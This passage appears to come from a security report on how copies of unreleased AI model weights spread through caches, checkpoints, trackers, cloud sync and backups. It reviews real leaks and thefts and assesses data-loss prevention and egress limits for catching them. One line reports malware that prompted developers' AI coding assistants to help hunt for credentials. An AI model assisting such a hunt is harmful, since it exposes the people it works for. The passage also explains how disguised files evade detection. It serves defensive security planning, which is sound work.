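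Hosted development machines can have a similar problem. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, rents out workspaces with a working folder that persists between jobs. It recommends the folder for code and settings and warns that storing a lot of data there affects workspace snapshots and clones. The warning is presumably about speed and storage, but if a clone includes the folder's contents, a colleague who clones the workspace for its code also receives any checkpoint stored there.

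### Backup and folder sync

Microsoft's OneDrive can sync a laptop's Desktop, Documents and Pictures folders, so that anything a user saves there also goes to cloud storage. Microsoft recommends that administrators turn this on silently for new PCs, because people are used to saving files in those folders and will then have a backup they can open from any device. Macs have matching policies. Microsoft also lists a policy that prevents users from turning the sync off, and another that keeps the folders out of OneDrive.

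This is sensible for most office files. But when a researcher downloads a 4 GB model to the Documents folder, the company's policy creates a second copy that the researcher did not request and, under the stricter policy, could not prevent.

This sync goes to the employer's account, but the same laptop may also have a personal account on it. Microsoft's *OneDrive* (2025) states that people have long been able to use personal OneDrive accounts on company Windows machines unless an administrator has blocked them. In mid-2025 Microsoft started prompting users to add a personal OneDrive account if they had already signed in to Windows with a personal Microsoft account and were using the company's OneDrive. Administrators can suppress the prompt. Once someone accepts it, the personal and company folders appear in the same file browser, and the user can drag a checkpoint from one to the other.

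Folder sync misses the Hugging Face cache, which is in the home directory but outside the synced folders. A backup of the whole home directory may include it. According to Hugging Face's *Understand caching*, a small file marks the cache so that backup programs can skip it. This marker follows a convention from bford.info and works only with backup programs that support it.

It can be hard to tell what a backup leaves out. Time Machine, the Mac's backup program, used to store a list of its standard exclusions in every backup. The Eclectic Light Company's *Exclude or include items in backup, search, iCloud Drive and QuickLook preview* (2026) reports that the list is missing from backups made since the upgrade to Tahoe, a recent version of macOS. An administrator therefore has to open a backup to check whether it contains a model.

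Backups also keep copies of files after the originals are deleted. When a researcher deletes a checkpoint from a laptop, as the company wanted, last week's backup still contains it.

### One fine-tuned model, a month later

These routes can combine. Suppose a company has an unreleased model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The official copy is in the company's private repository on the Hub.

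A researcher loads the model on a development machine, where the library caches it. She fine-tunes it for 2,000 steps with Trainer's default settings, producing four 80 GB checkpoints. She has set the company's tracker to store the final model, and the tracker leaves its upload files on the machine, as it did for the user on GitHub.

She then opens Colab with her own Google account and downloads the final model from the tracker to try some prompts. The results are good, so she converts the model to 4 bits in the notebook and saves the 4 GB file to her Google Drive before the virtual machine expires. She downloads the file from Drive to the Documents folder of her company laptop and runs it. OneDrive uploads the Documents folder, and the company's backup software copies the laptop's disk overnight.

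A month later she is working on something else. The virtual machine and everything on it are gone. The following copies are still there, not counting the official one:

| Copy | Size | What made it | Who controls it | Would a central inventory show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model in the development machine's cache | 16 GB | Loading library | Company | Only after a scan of the machine |
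| Four training checkpoints on the development machine | 320 GB | Trainer's default | Company | Only after a scan of the machine |
| Final model in the tracker | 16 GB | Her setting | Tracker company, through the employer's account | Yes, if it includes the tracker |
| Upload files on the development machine | 16 GB | Tracker | Company | Only after a scan of the machine |
| 4-bit version in Google Drive | 4 GB | Her choice | The researcher | No |
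| 4-bit version on the laptop | 4 GB | Her choice | Company, if it manages the laptop | Only after a scan of the laptop |
| 4-bit version in OneDrive | 4 GB | Company's sync policy | Company | As a file, but perhaps not as a model |
| 4-bit version in the laptop's backup | 4 GB | Company's backup software | Company | Only as part of the backup |

That makes eleven copies totaling 384 GB, from a 16 GB original. She asked for three: those in the tracker, in Google Drive and on the laptop. Default settings and company policies created the other eight. If the company's inventory covers its official storage and its tracker, it lists only one of the eleven.

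Suppose she then deletes the project folder on the development machine. This removes the four checkpoints and frees 320 GB, but seven copies remain, including all those outside the development machine.

The company could find most of the rest by scanning its own machines. Cached models are the easiest to identify, because Hugging Face's scanning command reports each model's name, size and when it was last used. Converted files are harder to identify, because they have whatever names their makers gave them. No scan can reach the copy in Google Drive, so the company will learn of it only if she mentions it or a log recorded the transfer.

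If she had used a notebook on a company server, there would be no copy in Google Drive. The server would hold a 16 GB download and a 4 GB conversion, and nothing would delete them after 12 hours. She would have left one more copy, but the company would control all of them, which is probably better. If she had started from a public model, only the cached original would be harmless.

### How often this happens

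The manuals show that these tools make extra copies in ordinary use. The only evidence of how often an unreleased model's weights end up on a laptop is a small amount of testimony.

Thiergart made her remark about researchers' laptops in May 2025, while explaining where companies keep model weights. She then said that her talk covered only closed models, so she presumably did not mean public models that researchers had downloaded. Her task force had about 40 members from across the industry, but she named no company and did not say whether the laptops held a company's best models or small experimental ones. She also gave no date for the reduction she expected.

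An earlier, weaker account comes from the Washington Times (2024), which interviewed the heads of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies and had investigated security at AI companies in coordination with the State Department. Gladstone had met people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, and had heard of individuals running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, described staff taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work.

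This account is second-hand, and Gladstone would not name the companies, to protect its sources. The story also leaves out whether the laptops had weights on them, which matters most here. A researcher in a café may be connected to a model on a server, or running a small public one. The newspaper's worry about the laptop experiments was that someone might lose control of an AI system, which is a different problem from theft. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

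Both accounts are old for this field. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026 is more recent, but it specifies where work with direct access to weights should happen, not where it happens now. A company could learn a lot about its own machines by scanning their caches, but would have little reason to publish the result.

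## What recorded leaks and thefts show

As of early October 2026, there seems to be no public case of anyone stealing a leading AI company's unreleased weights from a researcher's laptop. Weights have leaked, but the two best-known leaks came from people outside the company who had been allowed to hold a copy. Staff and intruders have mostly taken documents, source code and credentials (the passwords, keys and login tokens that give access to other systems).

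### Copies passed on by people allowed to hold them

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of all four models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files totalled about 235 GB. Everyone who downloads a torrent also helps to distribute it, so closing one server does not stop the files from spreading.

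The leaker published the weights, so nobody had to detect this leak. One GitHub user proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's download instructions. Meta said that people had tried to get around its approval process and asked some sites to remove the material, but by then there were too many copies to recall. Within days of the leak, a programmer had released llama.cpp, which ran the smallest model on an ordinary laptop.

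No one has publicly identified the leaker, so it isn't known whether the files came from a laptop, a university server or somewhere else. The source hardly matters for Meta's own security, because every approved applicant received a complete set of weights and stored it on a machine that Meta did not control.

Mistral, a French AI company, lost a model in a similar way. In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral offered only through its own servers. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. He left a comment on the upload suggesting that the account might credit Mistral, and did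 not demand the model's removal.

The leaked files were quantised versions, the largest at about 5 bits per weight. People could still run the model, compare it with others and build on it, so quantisation gave Mistral little protection. Mensch also said that the leaked version was watermarked with a hidden mark for tracing copies. He didn't say whether the mark led Mistral to the customer.

Stricter rules for Meta's or Mistral's own researchers would probably not have prevented either leak, because both companies had chosen to send complete weights to outsiders. Both were also willing to share these models to some extent, so the leaks are weak evidence about how well either company guarded its most secret work.

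### Staff who copied files to personal accounts

The best-documented theft by an employee of an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. His job, working on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, gave him access to confidential material about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded this material to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Before uploading it, he copied it into another program on his company laptop and changed its format, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

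Official counts of what he took have changed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024, cited more than 500 files. The 2025 indictment cited more than 1,000. After the trial, the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cited more than 2,000 pages.

None of these accounts mentions model weights. The files Ding took described Google's custom AI chips, the machines that hold them, a special network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding had started a company in China and told potential investors that he could build such a computer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

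Google did not discover the main series of uploads for 19 months. The indictment sets out how it happened:

- On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed.
- On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted all copies of Google's non-public information, and did not mention the earlier uploads.
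- On 26 December he resigned.
- On or about 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

Google was already logging employees' transfers to outside storage services, so it could find the old uploads once it had a reason to look. It also compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. A colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, at Ding's request, on three days in early December while Ding was in China.

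Ding's signed statement falsely reassured Google. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen material from his cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. If so, he did it after stating that he no longer had any.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts his fine at $25,000, while Miller (2026),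 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has made similar allegations against Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers. Li helped to train Grok and had access to parts of all the company's technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his company laptop to storage that he controlled personally. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day he signed a certificate saying that he had returned everything.

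xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened and 10 days after Li left, in a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. According to the complaint, Li had renamed and compressed the files and deleted logs from his machine. He then admitted the copying at two meetings, with his lawyer present, and in a handwritten statement. The complaint also says that he changed the password of the main storage account on the day xAI confronted him, and later said that he couldn't remember it. When xAI examined the devices he had handed over, it found further accounts that he had not disclosed.

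xAI lists model weights among its trade secrets, but its account of the copying does not say that Li took any. It refers to "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's. That could mean code, plans, weights or some mixture of them.

These are still allegations. xAI also sued OpenAI, and a judge dismissed that case for good in June 2026. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* adds that she considered it routine to ask job candidates about past projects. She did not decide what Li took.

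Both men had permission to open confidential files, so the issue was where they put them. xAI encrypted the disks on employees' devices, which protects files on a lost laptop but doesn't stop a logged-in employee from copying them. Once files are in a personal account, the employer depends largely on the employee's word and cooperation to get them deleted. Google accepted a false statement from its employee. xAI had a contractual right to check, but says it still could not get into the most important account.

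### Storage and keys left open by mistake

Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 TB of private data while sharing public models, the cloud-security company Wiz reported in September 2023. The researchers had published image-recognition code on GitHub, with a link to download the trained models from Microsoft's cloud storage. The link contained an access key that should have opened only the models, but it gave permission to read, change and delete files across the whole storage account.

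The account also held backups of two former employees' workstations. Wiz found passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages in the exposed data. It did not report finding unreleased model weights, though the backups could have included any private checkpoints the two had kept on their machines.

The link first appeared on GitHub in July 2020 and was due to expire in October 2021, but someone renewed it until 2051. Wiz found it in June 2023 while searching for badly configured storage, and Microsoft cancelled the key two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft said that no customer data had been exposed. Anyone who found the link in those three years could have copied the backups, or replaced the public models with altered ones that ran malicious code when a researcher loaded them.

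In 2025, Wiz looked for the same kind of mistake across the industry by searching GitHub for credentials leaked by companies on the AI 50, a *Forbes* list of promising privately held AI companies. It searched deleted copies and older versions of each company's public code, as well as the current version, and employees' personal accounts. It found working credentials from 65% of the companies it examined. One was a Hugging Face token that could have given access to about 1,000 private models. Others were keys to the experiment tracker Weights & Biases that exposed training data.

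The 65% is the share of companies with at least one confirmed leak, and some of the keys may not have given access to anything important. Wiz also sells tools that find leaked credentials, so it has an interest in the result. The token is stronger evidence, although the "about 1,000 private models" probably include many small experiments and duplicates. Of these cases, it comes closest to a researcher's mistake exposing a company's private weights in bulk. Wiz did not report that anyone had used the token to steal them.

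An earlier search found the same problem on a larger scale. In December 2023 the security company Lasso reported 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens in public code on GitHub and Hugging Face. They belonged to users at 723 organisations, including Meta. Lasso said it could have used them to steal more than 10,000 private models. Some of the tokens also gave write access, so an attacker could have tampered with models that other people download. Lasso warned the owners it could identify, and Hugging Face has since let users limit what a token can do.

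Wiz searched personal accounts, where a company's secrets can leak even if its own repositories are clean. A researcher testing an idea at home may paste a work token into a script and publish the script under their own name months later.

### Break-ins

In October 2022 an outsider broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing and drawing. NovelAI announced that the intruder had taken software and source code. The files that then spread by torrent also included the private weights of its image generator, which NovelAI had built from the public model Stable Diffusion. The announcement did not explain how the intruder got in, so it is unclear whether the theft started on an employee's machine. The image model was only a few gigabytes, which made it easy to share.

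The best detailed account of a break-in that did start on employees' machines comes from a company outside AI. The password manager company LastPass lost its customers' encrypted password vaults in 2022. The attacker first compromised a software engineer's company laptop and used it to reach a development system, where they took source code and some internal secrets. Reaching the customer backups in cloud storage required further keys, which only four engineers could get.

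The attacker then targeted the home computer of one of the four engineers, which had an outdated media program with a known flaw. The attacker used the flaw to install software that recorded keystrokes, and captured the engineer's master password after the engineer had completed the second login step. The password opened a company vault containing the keys, which the attacker used to copy the backups from the cloud. LastPass learned of this second attack when its cloud provider warned it about unusual activity. Until then, the attacker's actions had been hard to tell apart from the engineer's ordinary work because they came from a valid account.

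The incident involved customer backups rather than model weights, but an AI company has the same arrangement if it keeps its checkpoints on a well-guarded server and gives a few engineers the means to open it.

Other attackers reach many developers at once by putting malicious code in software that they install. In December 2022, an attacker targeted users of PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models, by publishing a package with the same name as one that PyTorch's test releases depended on. For five days, people who installed those releases on Linux could get the attacker's package instead of the real one. The attacker's package was downloaded more than 2,000 times.

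PyTorch's developers reported that the malicious package collected details of the machine, the keys that people use to log in to remote servers, and up to 1,000 other files from the user's home folder. It skipped any file of 100 KB or more. A 4 GB model is at least 40,000 times that size, so the attacker could not have taken the weights, but the login keys were small enough to take. The person responsible later claimed to be a security researcher who had deleted the data, which nobody outside could check.

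Later attacks followed the same pattern and used what they found faster. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, searched developers' machines for credentials. On some machines they prompted the developer's own AI coding assistant to help. The stolen credentials then appeared in public GitHub repositories. Attackers used some of them to make thousands of private repositories public, so a login stolen from one laptop could expose code that had never been on it.

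An attack of this kind reached OpenAI in May 2026. According to OpenAI, malicious versions of TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, infected two employees' devices. The malware took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories that those employees could access. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to customer data or of any compromise of its production systems or intellectual property. That statement presumably covers weights, since they are intellectual property. This is the company's own account, but it confirms that malware in ordinary developer software can get onto a machine inside a frontier AI company.

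### A laptop without weights

These break-ins suggest that a laptop's credentials can be worth more to a thief than the files on it. A researcher may have one small experimental model on the disk and a token that gives access to every checkpoint the team has made. The token is a short string that a thief can copy almost instantly, and it could be stored anywhere someone might look for a password.

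Research machines accumulate credentials, as they do copies, because it is convenient. Someone who uses a model hub, a code host, an experiment tracker and cloud storage usually logs in to each once and saves the login. Programs that run overnight need to log in without a person present, so their tokens often work without a second login step. Even if the researcher in the last section had deleted all her copies, her development machine would still have had a login that opened the company's official repository.

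In the earlier example, deleting a stray copy cut the risk of losing the weights from 20.8% to 1%, the attacker's chance of stealing the main copy. Suppose the stray copy was on a laptop that the attacker had a 20% chance of breaking into. Suppose also that half of such break-ins yield a working credential for the server. After the company deletes the stray copy, the chance of losing the weights is

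1 − (0.99 × 0.90) = 10.9%

Deleting the copy still nearly halves the risk, but most of the remaining risk comes from the same laptop. To get back to 1%, the company would also have to make the credential useless to a thief.

The numbers are invented, and a stolen credential is in some ways less useful to a thief than a stolen file. The company can cancel the credential, and the thief has to use it before it expires. It may open only part of the storage, and the server may record or refuse the download. Someone who copies a checkpoint from the laptop's disk faces none of these obstacles. A local copy is therefore more dangerous than a closely monitored credential that opens the same model, but less dangerous than an unmonitored credential that opens everything, such as Microsoft's link.

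### The cases together, and the ones that are missing

| Case | Who was responsible | What got out, or was exposed | Where it came from | How it came to light | Private weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Unknown | Four complete models | Probably an approved user's copy | The leaker published it | Yes |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee | Low-precision versions of an old model | The customer's copy | The leaker published it | Yes |
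| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Employee | Chip and data-centre documents | Google's network, through a company laptop | An alert, then a search of old logs | None reported |
| Li at xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Employee | Confidential files about Grok | Company laptop | Routine review of logs | Not specified |
| Microsoft, 2020–23 | Researchers, by mistake | 38 TB, including two workstation backups | Cloud storage | Wiz found the link | None reported |
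| Wiz's survey, 2025 | Staff at many companies, by mistake | Credentials, one for about 1,000 private models | Public code, including personal accounts | Wiz searched for them | Exposed, but no theft reported |
| Lasso's search, 2023 | Users at 723 organisations, by mistake | 1,681 Hugging Face tokens | Public code | Lasso searched for them | Exposed, but no theft reported |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Outside attacker | Source code and an image model | Code repositories | The files spread by torrent | Yes |
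| LastPass, 2022 | Outside attacker | Source code and customer vaults | Cloud storage, through work and home computers | Cloud provider's warnings | No |
| PyTorch test releases, 2022 | Someone claiming to be a researcher | Login keys and small files | Developers' machines | PyTorch's developers announced it | No, because of the size limit |
| Nx, 2025 | Outside attackers | Credentials, then private code | Developers' machines | Stolen data appeared on GitHub | None reported |
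| OpenAI, 2026 | Outside attackers | Some credentials | Code repositories, through two employees' devices | OpenAI announced it | None reported |

In all three cases where private weights definitely got out, the files became public. This is probably because public leaks are easier to detect. A model posted on a message board makes the news within hours, while a thief who runs it privately or passes it to a government has reason to keep quiet. Because the developer still has its own copy, it may not discover the theft unless it notices the transfer or the break-in.

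Companies can also take a long time to notice a theft, as Google did with Ding, or decide not to make it public. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The *New York Times* reported the breach in July 2024 and said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

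A developer whose model is stolen from a laptop may have no legal duty to report it. Breach-notification laws mostly cover personal data, and model weights are not normally treated as personal data. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state, but these include the theft of weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

The public cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often thieves take weights from researchers' machines. Nobody outside the companies knows how many laptops hold unreleased weights, how many of those attackers have broken into, or how many break-ins were detected. The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence against frequent, careless theft by people who publish what they take, but very weak evidence about theft by a patient intelligence agency, the kind of attacker RAND's top two security levels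 are meant to stop.

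## Data-loss prevention software

xAI says it found Li's alleged copying in the logs of software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. The usual name for software of this kind is data-loss prevention (DLP). It identifies sensitive files and then records, warns about or blocks attempts to move them.

DLP differs from access control, which decides who may open a file and would not have stopped Ding or Li, because both already had access. It also differs from an egress restriction, which limits where data may go when it leaves a network, or how much may leave, often regardless of what the data is. With DLP, a company can let a researcher upload a graph to a website but block the same researcher from uploading a checkpoint there.

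*Implementation of Security Systems for Detection and Prevention of Data Loss/Leakage* (2020) lists the decisions a company has to make before it can write any rules: which data is most sensitive, where people may store and process it, and which people and programs should have access. For example, a company can't write a rule for 4-bit versions of its model until it has decided whether they count as copies.

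### Where it runs

On a laptop, DLP is a background program that monitors what the user does with files. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* lists the actions its version can monitor, including uploads to cloud services, copies to USB drives and network folders, printing, and transfers into a remote desktop session. On Windows, it keeps enforcing its existing rules when the laptop is offline. The company must enrol each device, so a researcher's own computer isn't covered. The product runs on Windows and macOS, but most development machines with GPUs run Linux.

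DLP at the network gateway inspects traffic on its way to the internet. Most of that traffic is encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt it first. Cloudflare, which sells such a gateway, advises customers to check the rule, the traffic's route and the decryption if a rule works on a sample but not on live traffic. Coverage also varies by destination. Cisco's product scans only certain file types sent to web services it does not specifically support.

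DLP inside cloud services scans files in the company's own accounts, such as its OneDrive, and can stop people from sharing them with outsiders. It can't scan files in a personal Google Drive.

A copy can bypass all three. In the earlier example, the fine-tuned model went from the tracker company's storage to a Google machine without passing through the researcher's laptop or her employer's network. Only the tracker's logs could have shown the transfer. DLP on her laptop could not have detected anything until she downloaded the 4-bit version from Google Drive, after the copy in Drive had been made.

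### How it recognises a file

DLP can examine a file's contents or the circumstances in which someone moves it. These circumstances include the sender, receiver, format, time and amount of data, according to *TIDF-DLPM* (2022), which proposes a detection method.

The simplest clue is the file's name or type. A rule might cover all spreadsheets, or every file with a particular extension.

Data-loss prevention software traditionally identifies sensitive data by matching content patterns. To find credit card numbers, for example, it searches text for numbers of the right length, applies an arithmetic test that all real card numbers pass, and looks for related words nearby. Some products add classifiers, which are models trained on examples of sensitive and ordinary documents.

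A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing one character changes the hash completely. To catch edited documents, the software can hash many short passages and count the matches. *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013) calls full fingerprinting, a method of this kind, one of the most effective ways to find plagiarism and near-duplicates.

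A label is a tag, such as "Highly Confidential", that a person or program attaches to a file and that stays attached when the file moves. The software can act on the label without interpreting the rest of the file.

Rules can also use size, and thresholds in Microsoft's product range from bytes to terabytes. Other rules respond to the user's behaviour, such as a burst of uploads to an account they have never used before.

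### What it does after a match

The mildest response is to record the event. When someone copies a file to a USB drive, Microsoft's software can log the user, the time, the file's current and previous names, its size and hash, the program that made the copy, and the drive's serial number.

Microsoft's data-loss prevention software can show a warning, block a transfer unless the user gives a reason, or block it outright. It can also quarantine stored files. A simulation mode lets administrators see what a rule would catch before it takes effect.

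Records of a transfer are useful even when nothing blocks it, provided the company keeps them long enough. Microsoft's portals show DLP alerts for six months at most, so a customer who wanted to look back 19 months, as Google did in Ding's case, would have to keep the underlying logs longer.

### Why weights are hard to recognise

Vendors designed most of these methods for documents, but a weight file is almost entirely binary numbers, with no keywords to find. Microsoft's device software monitors file types such as Office documents, PDFs, archives and source code, but none of the common weight formats. According to Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference*, the scanner extracts at most 2 MB of text from a file. Even if a 16 GB checkpoint were all text, the scanner would extract only one part in 8,000 of it.

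Fingerprints work only on exact copies. A training run that saves 20 checkpoints produces 20 different hashes. Hashing short passages helps little, because ordinary training changes nearly every weight. Merged LoRA models are a partial exception, because if the researcher adapted only some of the matrices, the rest are identical to those in the base model and could still match. Converting a model to 4 bits replaces all the numbers it applies to and often changes the file format too. In the earlier example, the hash of the company's original model would have matched only the copy in the development machine's cache, out of eleven stray copies.

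Size is a poor clue by itself because researchers move large files all the time. Downloading the public 140 GB version of Llama generates much the same traffic as downloading a secret model of that size.

Administrators can make the problem worse by excluding folders from inspection to keep laptops fast. Microsoft allows such exclusions and confirms that the software then stops monitoring those folders altogether. A model cache is an obvious candidate for exclusion because its files are so large, but it is also one of the most likely places to find weights.

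### What makes them easier to recognise

The best time to mark a checkpoint is probably when the training software saves it, because the software can identify the model at that point and check whether it is confidential. The software can then label the file and add its hash to a central register. Microsoft's device software logs SHA-256 hashes, the same kind that Hugging Face uses to name large files in its cache. A security team could compare the logs with the register to find unaltered copies without reading the files.

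A label can still identify a model after the file's hash has changed, but only if each program that converts the model copies the label to the new file. A company can build this into its own tools, but not into every public tool researchers might use. Microsoft's device rules can act on labels, but Microsoft's example is a Word document, and a company would probably have to build its own labelling system for checkpoints.

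Common weight formats are also easy to detect with software designed to recognise them. A safetensors file, the standard format on Hugging Face, starts with a plain-text list of the model's matrices and their shapes. A GGUF file, which llama.cpp uses, starts with a fixed marker and usually names the architecture. A scanner that reads the start of the file can therefore identify weights even if the file has a misleading name. It can't distinguish a private fine-tune of Llama from the public version by the shapes alone, because the shapes are the same in both.

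Commercial products can at least identify weight files by their extension. Microsoft's *Help protect against sharing of a defined set of unsupported files* explains how administrators can list the extensions of file types that the software can't scan, then record or block uploads of those files and copies to USB drives or network folders. itelio's *Endpoint Data Loss Prevention now supports a pre‑curated file extension list*, which passes on a notice about the product, adds that from July 2026 the ordinary extension rules accept only types that the software can scan. Weight formats therefore need the separate feature for unsupported files.

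File size helps when a rule combines it with other clues. RAND expects the size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, and bandwidth caps rely on it too. A 1 GB threshold would catch the 4 GB model in the example and each 5 GB shard of a larger one, but would miss a 35 MB adapter.

### Approved programs

A company can also use program allowlisting, which lets a device run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company uses such a list on its devices, as one of more than 100 new controls it introduced around the release of Claude Opus 4. Together with software that watches for signs of an attack, the list is meant to block unauthorised programs and less sophisticated malware.

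An allowlist can block a personal file-sync program or an unapproved tool for running models. It does little to control how people use approved programs. Researchers need a browser and Python, and both can copy files. Malicious code in a Python package may also get past the allowlist by running inside Python, which is already approved.

The security standard that Anthropic was meeting in May 2025 covered weight theft by "basic" insiders, meaning staff without access to the systems that process weights. It excluded staff who had such access or could request it, a group that presumably includes many of the researchers who handle checkpoints. Anthropic did require a second person to approve each request for access to weights, and it said it was still working to reduce the exceptions to its controls.

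### False alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The following example is hypothetical. Suppose a company's staff and software make 100,000 large transfers a week, one of which is illicit. The DLP software flags 95% of illicit transfers and 1% of innocent ones:

true alerts = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 a week

false alerts = 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 a week

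That is about 1,050 false alerts for each true one. If each false alert takes ten minutes to check, they take about 167 hours a week, which is full-time work for four people. If the software also blocks the transfers it flags, it interrupts legitimate work 1,000 times a week.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is not unusually bad. ISACA's *Using machine learning to help detect sensitive information* describes a company's own classifier for sensitive documents, which had a rate of 0.8% on test data. That rate would still produce 800 false alerts a week.

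Palo Alto Networks, another DLP vendor, names overly general matching rules as a common cause of false alarms. Suppose the company protecting its weights narrows its rule to files that have a confidential-weights label or a known weight format and are being sent to an unapproved destination. The rule now flags only 200 transfers a week, but it also misses some thefts, because a thief may use a file without the label or in an unfamiliar format. If the illicit transfer has an 80% chance of being among the 200, the chance of catching it is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%.

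| Rule | Transfers checked each week | Chance of catching the illicit one | False alerts each week | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All large transfers, 1% false alarms | 100,000 | 95% | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Weights going to unapproved places, 1% false alarms | 200 | 76% | 2 | 2.6 |
| Weights going to unapproved places, 10% false alarms | 200 | 76% | 20 | 26 |

The last row is included because the false-alarm rate may well rise. The innocent transfers that remain, such as a researcher sending a checkpoint to an outside collaborator, look more like theft than the ones the rule has dropped. Even so, someone can read 20 alerts a week properly. The narrow rule is probably better in practice despite its lower detection rate, because a team with 1,000 alerts may not get to the real one. The company can still log the other transfers without raising alerts, in case it needs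 to search them later.

One theft a week is also a pessimistic assumption. If there were one theft a year, the broad rule would produce about 55,000 false alerts for each true one, and the narrow rule with 1% false alarms would produce about 140. *After the Breach* (2024), which discusses how companies detect attacks, suggests that as few as one event in a million may be malicious. It attributes the 2013 data breach at Target, a US retailer, to the difficulty of telling real alerts from false ones.

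### Tests of how well it works

The clearest independent test of DLP products is from 2015. Security researchers in Switzerland installed three major vendors' software on workstations and configured it to block documents containing email addresses or either of two made-up keywords. They then tried to send text, Word, Excel, PDF and compressed files out over the web.

All three products stopped ordinary file uploads through a browser, though one missed a compressed format. One did not check text that a user pasted into a web form. None could reliably stop a determined employee who used only a browser, and all three failed when a separate program, simulating malware, disguised the data before sending it. Trade magazines had given some of these products high ratings.

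The products have changed since the test, which did not measure false alarms. But the pattern is plausible for weights, because software that depends on recognising data will work poorly when someone deliberately disguises the data. It may still detect copies made by people who aren't trying to hide anything, and they probably make most of the stray copies on laptops.

Studies of detection methods have a different weakness. *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016) points out that several earlier studies created their "sensitive" documents from public articles, tweets and forum posts, so their accuracy on real secrets is uncertain. Companies rarely share real sensitive documents. *After the Breach* describes the same shortage of data in attack detection, where researchers often use synthetic data or simulated attacks.

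Broader evidence on whether security software reduces breaches is less encouraging. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) analysed 938 breaches at US hospitals between 2005 and 2013. They found that more security technology did not directly reduce breaches. The technology worked less well in hospitals that seemed to have adopted it mainly for show, which they identified from characteristics such as size, age and ownership. The study covered security technology in general, so it can't isolate the effect of DLP, and hospitals are very different from AI companies.

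There seems to be no published test of DLP on model weights. A company could run one on its own systems without risking a secret by labeling a public model as confidential and having staff move it around as they would in ordinary research, including as shards, adapters and 4-bit versions. It could then count how many of the transfers appear in the logs.

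## Limits on outgoing network traffic

An egress restriction applies whatever the data is, so renaming a checkpoint or converting it to an unfamiliar format makes no difference. DLP software can stop someone from moving a model only if it recognises the file as a model.

A limit on destination lets a server send data only to approved addresses. Engineers call the list of these addresses an allowlist, and they describe a network that refuses all other connections as "deny by default". A limit on quantity caps how fast data can leave, or how much can leave in a day, month or year.

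A limit on where data can be sent fails if a thief can also collect files from an approved address, and a limit on how much can be sent fails if what the thief wants is small. If a company uses both limits, a thief has to take a large model slowly and through an approved address.

### Where the boundary has to be

Most companies have a firewall between their network and the internet, but it can't stop a researcher from copying a checkpoint from a server to a laptop on the same office network, because the copy never passes through it. If the researcher then takes the laptop home, the firewall no longer filters the laptop's traffic unless the laptop sends all of it through the company's network.

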